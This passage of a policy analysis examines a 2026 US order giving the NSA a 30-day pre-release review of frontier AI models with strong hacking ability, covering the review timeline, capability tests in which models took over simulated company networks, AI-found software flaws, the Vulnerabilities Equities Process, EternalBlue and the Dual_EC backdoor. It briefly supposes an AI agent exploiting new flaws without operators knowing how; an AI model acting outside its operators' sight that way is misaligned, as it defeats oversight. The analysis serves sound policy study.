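The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is itself the first trusted partner. News reports often mistakenly describe the 30 days as a period before public release, as WIRED and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) did.

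The difference matters for defence because it affects how long partners such as banks and hospitals have to make repairs. Under the actual text, the partners' time starts when the government's head start ends, and the developer can make that period as long as it likes. If the 30 days ended with public release instead, officials and partners would have to share them, and each day the government had the model to itself would leave partners one less day for repairs.

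A developer could also skip the partner stage and release directly to the public, in which case the two readings would give the same dates. In the GPT-5.6 case, before the framework existed, the government asked OpenAI to hold back the public release while partners were already using the model. That isn't the sequence in the order, but it may help explain why so many people think the review is about public release.

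Press reports also commonly misstate Commerce's role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reported that the NSA, CISA and NIST must build the benchmark, but NIST is only a channel for consulting Commerce about the design. Breaking Defense wrote that the NSA must consult Commerce, among others, on how to define covered models. That is roughly right for the design stage, but Commerce is not on the separate list of people the NSA director must consult on the determination itself.

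The director can still ask. NSA and CAISI staff already meet through the TRAINS taskforce, and CAISI may well have tested the same model under its own agreement with the developer. But the order gives Commerce no grounds to complain if the director never asks.

### One model's path

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron in January 2027. The NSA takes two weeks to decide whether Heron qualifies, the company grants the full 30 days, and the partners then have the model to themselves for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6.

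| Date | Event | Basis in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Training ends and the company's staff start using Heron | None |
| 11 January | The company asks whether Heron qualifies | Section 3(b)(i) |
| 25 January | The NSA director designates Heron a covered frontier model | Section 3(a) |
| 1 February | The government's 30 days begin | Section 3(b)(ii) |
| 3 March | Trusted partners get Heron | Section 3(b)(ii) and (iii) |
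| 16 March | The company releases Heron to the public | None |

The government gets Heron 43 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government would get access on 14 February, only 17 days before the partners. Under the 90-day draft, the partners could have had to wait until 2 May and the public until 15 May.

The timeline also shows a gap in the order. Deciding on 25 January whether Heron qualifies requires running the classified tests on it, so the government needs some access before its 30 days begin. The order sets no limit on that earlier access and no deadline for the NSA's answer. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the start of the clock, the grounds for extending it and the consequences when it runs out are undefined. If Heron's clock started with the company's first request on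 11 January, the partners could have the model on 10 February, three weeks sooner.

The company can drop out at any stage. It could give the government ten days of early access, or give none and release Heron on the day it finished training. The order leaves open whether the government would then use export controls.

### Thirty and ninety days at the current pace of releases

Sacks said the change from 90 days to 30 was "a game changer" because it let companies take part without delaying their releases. Its effect depends on how often new models appear. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn.

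If every one of those models had been covered and Google had kept up that pace, the average number under review at once would have been the release rate multiplied by the length of a review:

- 30-day reviews: 4/49 × 30 ≈ 2.4 models
- 90-day reviews: 4/49 × 90 ≈ 7.3 models

So reviewers would have been reviewing two or three Google models at any time under the signed order, and seven or eight under the draft. If three companies had each released models at Google's rate, the average would have been about 7 models under the order and 22 under the draft. All four autumn models came out within 49 days, so under the draft their reviews would all have overlapped for at least 41 days.

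These figures are upper limits, because companies release many smaller and cheaper models that are unlikely to lead the field in hacking, and the threshold presumably exists to exclude them. But somebody may still need to test a model to find out whether it meets the threshold. Google alone released about two and a half models a month, while CAISI had averaged about two evaluations a month across all developers.

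Overlapping reviews delay each model, but they don't by themselves reduce the number a company can release in a year if the government has enough testers. Google had a new model ready about every 12 days. At that pace, a model leaving a 90-day review would already have seven successors, compared with two after a 30-day review, so the length of the review would matter a great deal to an AI company competing for customers.

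Sacks's claim that a 30-day review causes no delay is true only if the review runs alongside work the company has to do anyway, such as its own safety tests. In August the government asked companies to provide models as close to release as possible, when less of that work remains. A full 30-day review of a finished model would usually delay its release, unless the company had already planned to wait.

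The shorter period also has a drawback for the government. The Congressional Research Service says one possible weakness of the scheme is that the review could be too short to identify the risks. Thirty days is generous by the standards of outside testers, some of whom have had less than a week, but much less so for an agency that wants to find and repair flaws in its own networks.

### The August 2026 framework

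On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present, and other reports add Google. Attending didn't commit a company to submitting its models, and there is no public list of companies that have agreed to do so. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that weren't briefed may stay out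 because they don't know what they would be joining (*White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*).

Nearly everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who heard about them at or around that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. Closed-source means that the developer keeps the model's weights to itself. The framework doesn't clearly define the other two terms.

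"National security risks" could also cover more than hacking, the only ability the order tells the departments to measure. The framework might extend the scheme to biological weapons, for instance, or the sources might have been summarising loosely. The difference would matter to a company training a model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking.

Several officials from different offices carry out the review, so the NSA's power over designation doesn't necessarily give it control of everything that happens in the following 30 days. The reports don't name the offices, but CAISI could be one of them.

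The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly doesn't restrict them after release. On the day companies heard this, Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*.

The exclusion is odd from a security point of view. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards if the NSA finds something alarming a month after release. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a test would be most useful before release.

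The gap may matter less than it seems, for two reasons. First, the Chinese companies that worry Washington most were never likely to send the NSA their unreleased models. Second, open-weight models have trailed closed ones. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it found the model about four months behind in hacking. The NSA would therefore probably see similar abilities in a closed model first, unless an American company releases the weights of a model that leads the field.

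Some open-weight developers aren't pleased to be exempt either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

**Storage and staff access.** During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without specifying whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, who often start using a model long before any outsider sees it. If she is right, the review would interrupt that use and seriously disrupt a company that relies on its newest model to do AI research.

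The rule might instead apply to government employees. The order requires protection against insider risk when the government gets access, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a tempting target. Logs and restrictions on officials would be a reasonable response to these risks, but the sources' description fits either reading.

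Nor does the talk of storage settle whether officials would send queries to the company's servers or receive a copy of the weights.

### What the NSA wants, and what it has confirmed

The NSA's clearest public statement came on 27 August, when deputy director Tim Kosiba told an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said the agency would take advantage of that access. He also described extensive conversations with the companies that build frontier models, and said people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

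Kosiba's phrase "all the models" goes well beyond the order, which offers the government early access only to models above the hacking threshold. But he didn't say he meant unreleased models, and the NSA can get released ones as a customer, as NSPM-11 encourages it to do. His remark is therefore good evidence that the agency wants AI for its own work, but weak evidence that it wants to test every model before release.

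Kosiba didn't identify the companies, say which models the NSA was using, or disclose whether anyone had given it an unreleased one. Defense One concluded that his comments didn't establish that the pre-release programme was fully operational. The New York Times reported that the agency was already experimenting with Mythos at the time, but an agency can arrange such access with a company without using the order's 30-day process.

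Other cases since June are just as hard to classify. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, as Forlini reported, but the framework didn't exist yet. This and OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 show that companies will provide early access when the government asks, or when they expect it to. Neither case shows how long the NSA had the model, or whether the NSA was the agency that tested it.

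On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on cryptography. American AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies and companies assessed the discoveries together and found no immediate, widespread threat. This is the best public confirmation so far that developers bring dangerous findings to the NSA. But a company can share a finding without sharing the model that produced it, and the statement as reported doesn't mention the 30-day process.

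The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has often tested American models before release. If the institute counts as a trusted partner, it may now have to wait for the NSA to finish. Otherwise, the order's text doesn't limit when a developer can give it a model, though the secret framework might.

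There is no public record of the NSA director designating any model, or of a company completing a 30-day review. In early August, De Mooy put the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100. No explanation of how they were chosen has been published. The order provided no new money, so the NSA and its partners must pay for the benchmark and reviews from existing budgets. The government hasn't disclosed how many people are doing the testing.

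## What could intelligence agencies do with early access that others cannot?

Supporters of early access for intelligence agencies make four arguments. Defenders would have time to repair software before attackers get the same model. People with security clearances could judge dangers that outsiders can't see. The government would know what rivals will soon be able to do. And American spies and cyber forces would have the best tools first.

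The June 2026 order offers the government first access to models and gives the NSA control over designation. Defending the order requires showing why the NSA should get a model before everyone else and why it should run the process, not just that it would find the model useful.

Himes asked for less than the order provides. He wanted the NSA to have the most capable tools because it is "where our real computational brains are", but he also thought officials should be studying these models "across the government", Defense One reported. He didn't ask for the NSA to go first or run the tests. He thought the government should look after its relationship with Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the Defense Department over being labeled a supply chain risk. He said the feud could become a "massive liability" for national security if it dragged on.

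### Time to repair software

Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth both made the lead-time argument in July, when the White House (2026) launched a clearinghouse for software flaws. Bessent promised to use frontier AI "to stay ahead of our adversaries", and Hegseth spoke of a "wartime footing" for patching. The argument has four premises:

1. The new model finds serious flaws that people and earlier tools missed.
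2. Attackers will get an equally good model, but not for some months.
3. Defenders can write and install repairs in that time.
4. The people with early access make the repairs themselves, or pass on what they find to those who do.

There is good evidence that Mythos meets the first condition. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes exercises in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

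The institute also tested Mythos Preview on *The Last Ones*, the 32-step simulated company network it later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Mythos was still improving at the cap, so an attacker with more money to spend might get further.

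In May, a newer version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it was also the first model to complete a second simulation, focused on the computers that run industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulated networks have no defenders, so the institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside the network. It couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

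Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes what Mythos Preview found in real software. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

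In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic won't release the details behind its numbers. If he is right, early access to Mythos is worth less, because defenders could do the same work with a model they can already buy.

Anthropic partly agrees with him. It acknowledged that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, but thought Mythos was better at turning flaws into attacks. CAISI's scores fit that view, since Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 at building attacks but not at solving hacking puzzles.

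### How long the head start lasts

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The first sign of this came in July, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when Kimi K3 took over the simulated company network once. But on average Kimi K3 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, well short of Mythos.

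A head start for the government uses up some of this time. Suppose attackers get an equally good model 120 days after the developer first shares its own, roughly the gap CAISI measured for GLM-5.2's hacking ability. By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to install it. The table compares partners who get the model immediately with partners who wait 30 days for the government to finish.

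| Time needed for repairs | Partners start on day 0 | Partners start on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days to write a patch, 45 to install it | Users are safe by day 59 | Users are safe by day 89 |
| 90 days to write a patch | Users have 30 days to install it | Users have no time to install it |

If open-weight models stay about four months behind frontier models, a full 30-day government window takes a quarter of the time that private defenders would otherwise have. The lost time would matter much less if the lead were 12 months. It would also matter less if officials quickly passed on the flaws they found.

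### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In Project Glasswing's first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic's May report gave no total of the flaws the partners had fixed.

The public figures on repairs are mostly for open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count on its disclosure dashboard, which stood as follows on 2 November:

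| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

The code's maintainers, who are often volunteers, had fixed about 12% of the issues reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, usually because the maintainers had asked for every report, so some will be false alarms.

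Many of the reports were also new. Anthropic had added 4,613 of the 7,349 entries in its public ledger since September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But even if all 629 fixes had been for the older entries, maintainers would have fixed less than a quarter of them.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck could find only 217 fixes in the ledger, against Anthropic's total of 629. This may be because Anthropic withholds some details until a disclosure deadline passes. Garrity also counted 1,654 duplicates. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Other people are evidently finding some of the same flaws, so a flaw may not stay secret for long.

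In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. By then, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The average leaves out flaws that hadn't yet been fixed, so the true figure was probably much longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer software cURL, received 45 reports and examined 34. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

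Companies repairing their own code do much better. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in its October batch alone and attributed the number to AI bug hunting, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Its customers still have to test and install the patches.

Attackers often exploit flaws before vendors patch them. The security firm Mandiant reported in March that patches came out an average of seven days after exploits (Cybersecurity Dive, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

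The NSA would have the same difficulty as other defenders. It can scan military networks itself, but those networks presumably run a lot of commercial and open-source software, so many repairs would depend on outside suppliers. Thirty days is often too short for a permanent repair, but it is enough time for the agency to disconnect a vulnerable system or watch it more closely until a patch arrives.

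### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The government's main response to the backlog is Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the Treasury had to form under the June order. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, check reports, and get the most urgent patches to the people who need them. It opened in mid-July. The White House announced that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports, but published no figures.

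In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software that screens vulnerability reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Valid reports go into an existing system, run by Carnegie Mellon University, for telling software makers about flaws. Garrity found so many duplicates that this could save maintainers a lot of time.

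The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive saw some value in the project but doubted its design. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also said the Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships for this work. Alex Stamos, the security chief of a company that sells AI code security, wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead, since Congress had already given it the job of warning people about flaws.

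Lightwell, a commercial clearinghouse from IBM and Red Hat, offers a rough comparison with Gold Eagle. It has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java code since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. The two companies committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to it, while Gold Eagle must use existing government resources. Gold Eagle has no comparable public count of repairs.

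Participation is voluntary, and Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia told Bessent that relying on volunteers would put the banking system at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent thought the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety.

Banks have their own reason to hesitate, because the Treasury had promised to keep their scan results private and away from regulators, but Gold Eagle exists to share findings across the government. In American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub*, Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said the biggest risk was not knowing who would get the data. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the exchange also relies on liability protections in a separate information-sharing law.

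A central store of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a thief, and Moussouris called it a "juicy target". The Treasury is already having trouble with intruders. In December, bank regulators had to defend their security practices to Congress after a Treasury system was breached, according to Bracken (2026) in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

### Who actually gets the extra time

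Giving intelligence agencies early access to a model doesn't automatically extend that access to the agencies that defend civilian networks. In April 2026 the NSA and Commerce's testing centre had Mythos, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA's defensive role made it an obvious candidate, but the June order's provision for sharing defensive tools was still two months away.

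It is also unclear whether the NSA was using Mythos for defence. Axios reported in April that most organisations with the model were scanning their own systems, but its sources couldn't say what the NSA was doing with it.

The extra time from the NSA's early access to Mythos wouldn't help many victims, such as companies that never change default passwords. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, often with cheap open models, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that the attackers used leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. CyberScoop reported the centre's view that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks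 it had seen.

The centre's evidence is a weaker objection when the goal is to protect military networks. It covers what attackers are doing now with cheap models, but the NSA also has to worry about foreign intelligence services that can afford to look for new flaws. Better models may also make that search affordable for ordinary criminals.

On balance, the lead-time argument is a good reason to give the NSA early access for the systems it protects, and an equally good reason to give it to software makers and CISA. Glasswing partners found their 10,000 flaws without waiting for a government-only period, and giving the NSA access first would have delayed them. Early access for this purpose does not require the NSA to decide which models count as dangerous.

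### Knowledge that only cleared staff have

A model's danger depends on what it is used to attack and on what attackers can already do without it. The NSA knows how American classified networks work and how foreign hackers break into systems, and it can't share much of this with people who lack clearances. An outside tester might therefore rate a model as harmless when it would give a hostile state an ability that state lacks, or as alarming when the state already has something better.

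The White House accepted this reasoning when it classified the benchmark in the June order. In its analysis of the order, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees this as a shift from public discussion of AI safety towards national security assessment.

The UK institute couldn't tell from its results whether Mythos would get past active defenders, and it plans to build harder simulations to find out. The NSA could test this in secret by running a model against a copy of a real military network, with the real defences in place. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) lists testing the security of classified networks as one form the agency's access might take.

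Secret knowledge also helps with the patching backlog. Hackaday reported that by October, Microsoft's vulnerabilities for the year had passed 4,000, but CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its public list of flaws known to be exploited. An agency that knows what foreign hackers are using can tell defenders which few flaws to fix first. It may also know about attacks that nobody else has noticed, which CISA's list would miss.

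People outside the intelligence agencies can also get clearances. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Commerce staff could run many secret tests if the NSA helped design them. They would still lack some of the NSA's knowledge, because a clearance doesn't entitle its holder to every secret, and the agency guards information about its sources especially closely.

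This makes a strong case for the NSA to test models before their release and to help write the classified tests. The 2024 memorandum gave it a similar role while leaving Commerce at the centre. The case for giving the NSA access before others is weaker, since a bank using the model in the same month wouldn't spoil the NSA's test. Only people with access to the secrets can set a secret threshold, but they could be a group of cleared officials from several agencies, not just the NSA. The NSA could also tell this group how a model scored without explaining how foreign hackers work.

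### Warning of what rivals will soon have

If American developers are some months ahead, their unreleased models give officials a preview of what China and criminal groups will have later. This appealed to the national security officials who feared a major AI-enabled attack after Mythos appeared. Economic officials worried more about delaying new products, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*.

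Forecasts are a poor substitute for early access to the models. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the new trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over six months, ability would grow by about 70% at the first rate and more than double at the second. Officials planning their defences around the older estimate would have badly underestimated AI hacking ability by April.

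However, this warning came from a civilian institute, which published its main results. The NSA can add what it learns from spying on rivals, such as how far along a Chinese developer is or whether a foreign military has started using a model. For much of that work, it could compare its intelligence with someone else's test results.

Companies can also warn the government without handing over a model, as they did with their discoveries about cryptography. The NSA apparently went beyond assessing that warning. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". This shows how easily a warning role can grow into a controlling one, but it isn't evidence that the NSA needed control to receive the warning.

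An earlier warning is more useful, so this is a reason to give agencies access during development, perhaps well before the 30-day window opens. The access doesn't need to be exclusive for this purpose, because officials learn just as much about China's likely abilities if CISA and a hundred companies have the model on the same day.

### The best tools first

The last argument is that American agencies should have better tools than their opponents. The White House took this view in NSPM-11 when it called for national security staff to get the best models without delay. Kosiba's wish for access to "all the models", which Defense One reported, is consistent with this view, as is one reading of Himes's remark about hacking tools.

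Intelligence agencies want early access partly for routine work. The NSA collects huge amounts of intercepted communications and signals from radar and weapons systems. Its cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, expects AI to help analysts do work that now takes days or weeks "much more quickly," according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The military's Cyber Command, which shares a leader with the NSA, also wants models for attacking and defending networks.

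A lead of a few weeks is only valuable if the agencies can use it. In the spring, Gen. Joshua Rudd, who heads both organisations, set up a task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. If installing a model there takes longer than 30 days, the head start will end before the agencies can use it. Former military leaders and people in the industry told Axios that getting models into use quickly was Cyber Command's bigger challenge.

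Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, is trying to solve this by building systems that let operators switch easily between models. He wants the strongest models available, regardless of who made them, and would consider Chinese open-source ones. In April he said his operators were "very well set for what they need right now". His position supports wide choice and fast installation more than early access to each new American model.

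Still, advantage is the only one of the four arguments that gives a reason to withhold a model from others. A tool for finding flaws is most useful to a spy while the target's defenders don't have it. It becomes less useful as defenders fix their software, including those who protect foreign networks running the same programs as American ones. An official who cares mainly about advantage would therefore want a long period of early government access and few trusted partners, while one who cares about lead time would want the partners to start at once.

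## Does the NSA's spying mission conflict with testing models?

The NSA's director has to do both of those officials' jobs. Before taking the job, Rudd named signals intelligence and cybersecurity as the agency's two core missions in his answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*. He called the NSA's work "inextricably linked" with that of Cyber Command, which he also leads.

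The NSA's spying mission conflicts with testing models because a model that is good at hacking finds flaws in software that both Americans and foreigners use. If the NSA reports a flaw to the software's maker, everyone gets the fix, including the people the agency spies on. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can keep using it, but so can anyone else who finds it. CAISI doesn't face this conflict because it only tests models and has no use for an unfixed flaw.

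The NSA is in the same position with encryption. Rudd told the senators that widespread encryption was a significant challenge for foreign intelligence, and that the NSA was well placed to help meet it. In another answer, he described the agency as the government's focal point for cryptography in national security systems. So the agency would like to be able to break some of the same encryption that it often needs to keep secure.

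Testing models also lets the NSA delay repairs without deciding to keep any particular flaw secret. While only the government has access to a covered model, the flaws that the trusted partners would have found with it stay unrepaired.

### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" is official jargon for competing interests) covers individual flaws. It dates from 2010 and was secret at first. The early policy, the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The current public charter, the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement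 or national security.

Ten bodies sit on the Equities Review Board: Commerce, Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, the CIA, the White House budget office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part as a piece of the Defense Department and also serves as the board's secretariat. The steps are:

1. An agency learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It sends the secretariat a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose or keep the flaw.
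2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day.
3. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object.
4. If one objects, the agencies involved have seven business days to settle the matter.
5. If they fail, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It normally meets once a month, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
6. If the answer is disclosure, someone tells the maker, where possible within seven business days. If the government keeps the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

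The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh the help that disclosure would give attackers. It weighs those points against the flaw's value for spying, military operations or police work, and asks whether the agencies could get access another way. It also considers relations with industry and allies. Instead of fully disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret, the board can choose a middle option, such as telling defenders how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

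As secretariat, the NSA gets no extra vote, but it sees every submission first and keeps the records. Under the charter, flaws in any cryptography that the NSA has certified or approved also go to the NSA, which then submits them to the board.

A classified annex details exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with partners or by sensitive operations. An agency reports such flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are.

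Few figures are public. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that makers had already fixed and flaws the agency kept. Reuters reported at the time that the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them, which the percentage does not reflect. The first public count from the interagency process shows that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept. The journalist Kim Zetter reported that ten of the 39 had first come before the review board in earlier years, so the government had withheld them for some time.

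### A thousand flaws in a month

Suppose the NSA runs the imaginary model Heron on widely used software and gets 1,000 possible flaws in a month. Say 900 are real, close to the rate that reviewers found for Mythos, and 200 of those are already public. That leaves 700 for the board to consider.

- The secretariat would have to send out about 33 notices every working day.
- If one expert at each of the ten bodies spent an hour on each flaw, the work would take 7,000 hours a month, or about 44 people full time.
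- If agencies fought over only 5% of the flaws, the board would have 35 disputes to settle at its monthly meeting. At 15 minutes each, that is almost nine hours.

In 2023 the process disclosed 29 newly submitted flaws, or between two and three a month. That count excludes flaws the government kept secret, so the true workload was larger, though surely far below 700.

The NSA's recommendation in step 1 would therefore matter a great deal, because agencies with 33 notices a day and five days to object would let most recommendations through. The process might work better than it does now if the NSA recommended disclosure by default. But if it recommended keeping a few dozen of the best flaws, the defenders would have to spot those among hundreds of others.

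Some flaws might never reach the board. The process begins only when an agency decides it has a qualifying flaw, so it wouldn't cover model output that nobody has read. The charter also leaves out badly configured systems, which are behind many break-ins. An agency might also argue that its nondisclosure terms with an AI developer count as a partner agreement. The June order requires such terms, though they are presumably meant to protect the model, not the flaws it finds in other companies' software.

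AI agents create a harder case. An operator could tell an agent to get into a foreign network and never ask how it did so. The agent might find and use a new flaw, with only a long log as a record. The FBI faced a similar problem in 2016 after paying an outside party to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. It said it couldn't put the method through the process because it hadn't bought the technical details. With a capable enough agent, an agency could regularly use new flaws without "knowing" them in the charter's sense.

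The model itself isn't a vulnerability either, so no board has to approve keeping it from the partners for 30 days. That may be the largest gap, because the charter requires ten bodies to consider one flaw in a web browser but doesn't require them to consider a delay that could leave hundreds of flaws in place.

### What happened with EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

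On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, according to the UK's National Audit Office. The US government later blamed North Korea. Flashpoint's *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and Policy* (2017) describes how NotPetya, an even more destructive attack in June, used the same Windows flaw. After the Shadow Brokers' leaks led to demands for more openness, the Trump administration published the 2017 charter that November, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

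The NSA's secrecy was only part of the cause, because WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the patch and didn't. Some would probably have ignored an earlier patch too. But an earlier patch would have protected computers that people replaced or updated over those five years, and the thieves would have had a less useful tool to steal.

EternalBlue relied on a single flaw. A government store of flaws found by AI would be much more valuable to thieves, and so would a copy of an unreleased model without its safeguards. Thieves could also steal such a model from its developer, but early access gives them another place to steal it from.

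### Dual_EC and the suspicious seeds

The NSA kept quiet about the flaw in Microsoft's software that EternalBlue exploited. With Dual_EC it seems to have gone further and put a weakness into a standard published by the Commerce Department.

Dual_EC was a random number generator that NIST included in a 2006 standard. Encryption depends on secret keys, and computers make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. At each step it did two things:

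- It multiplied Q by s and gave out most of the digits of the result's x-coordinate as its "random" output.
- It multiplied P by s and took that result's x-coordinate as the next secret number.

This is safe if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But whoever chose the points could have picked them so that P = dQ for some number d that only they knew. Then they could calculate:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

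An eavesdropper who sees one output can reconstruct sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, which takes a computer very little time. An eavesdropper who also knows d can multiply sQ by it to get sP, and then compute the next secret number and every later output. Finding d is as hard as breaking elliptic-curve encryption.

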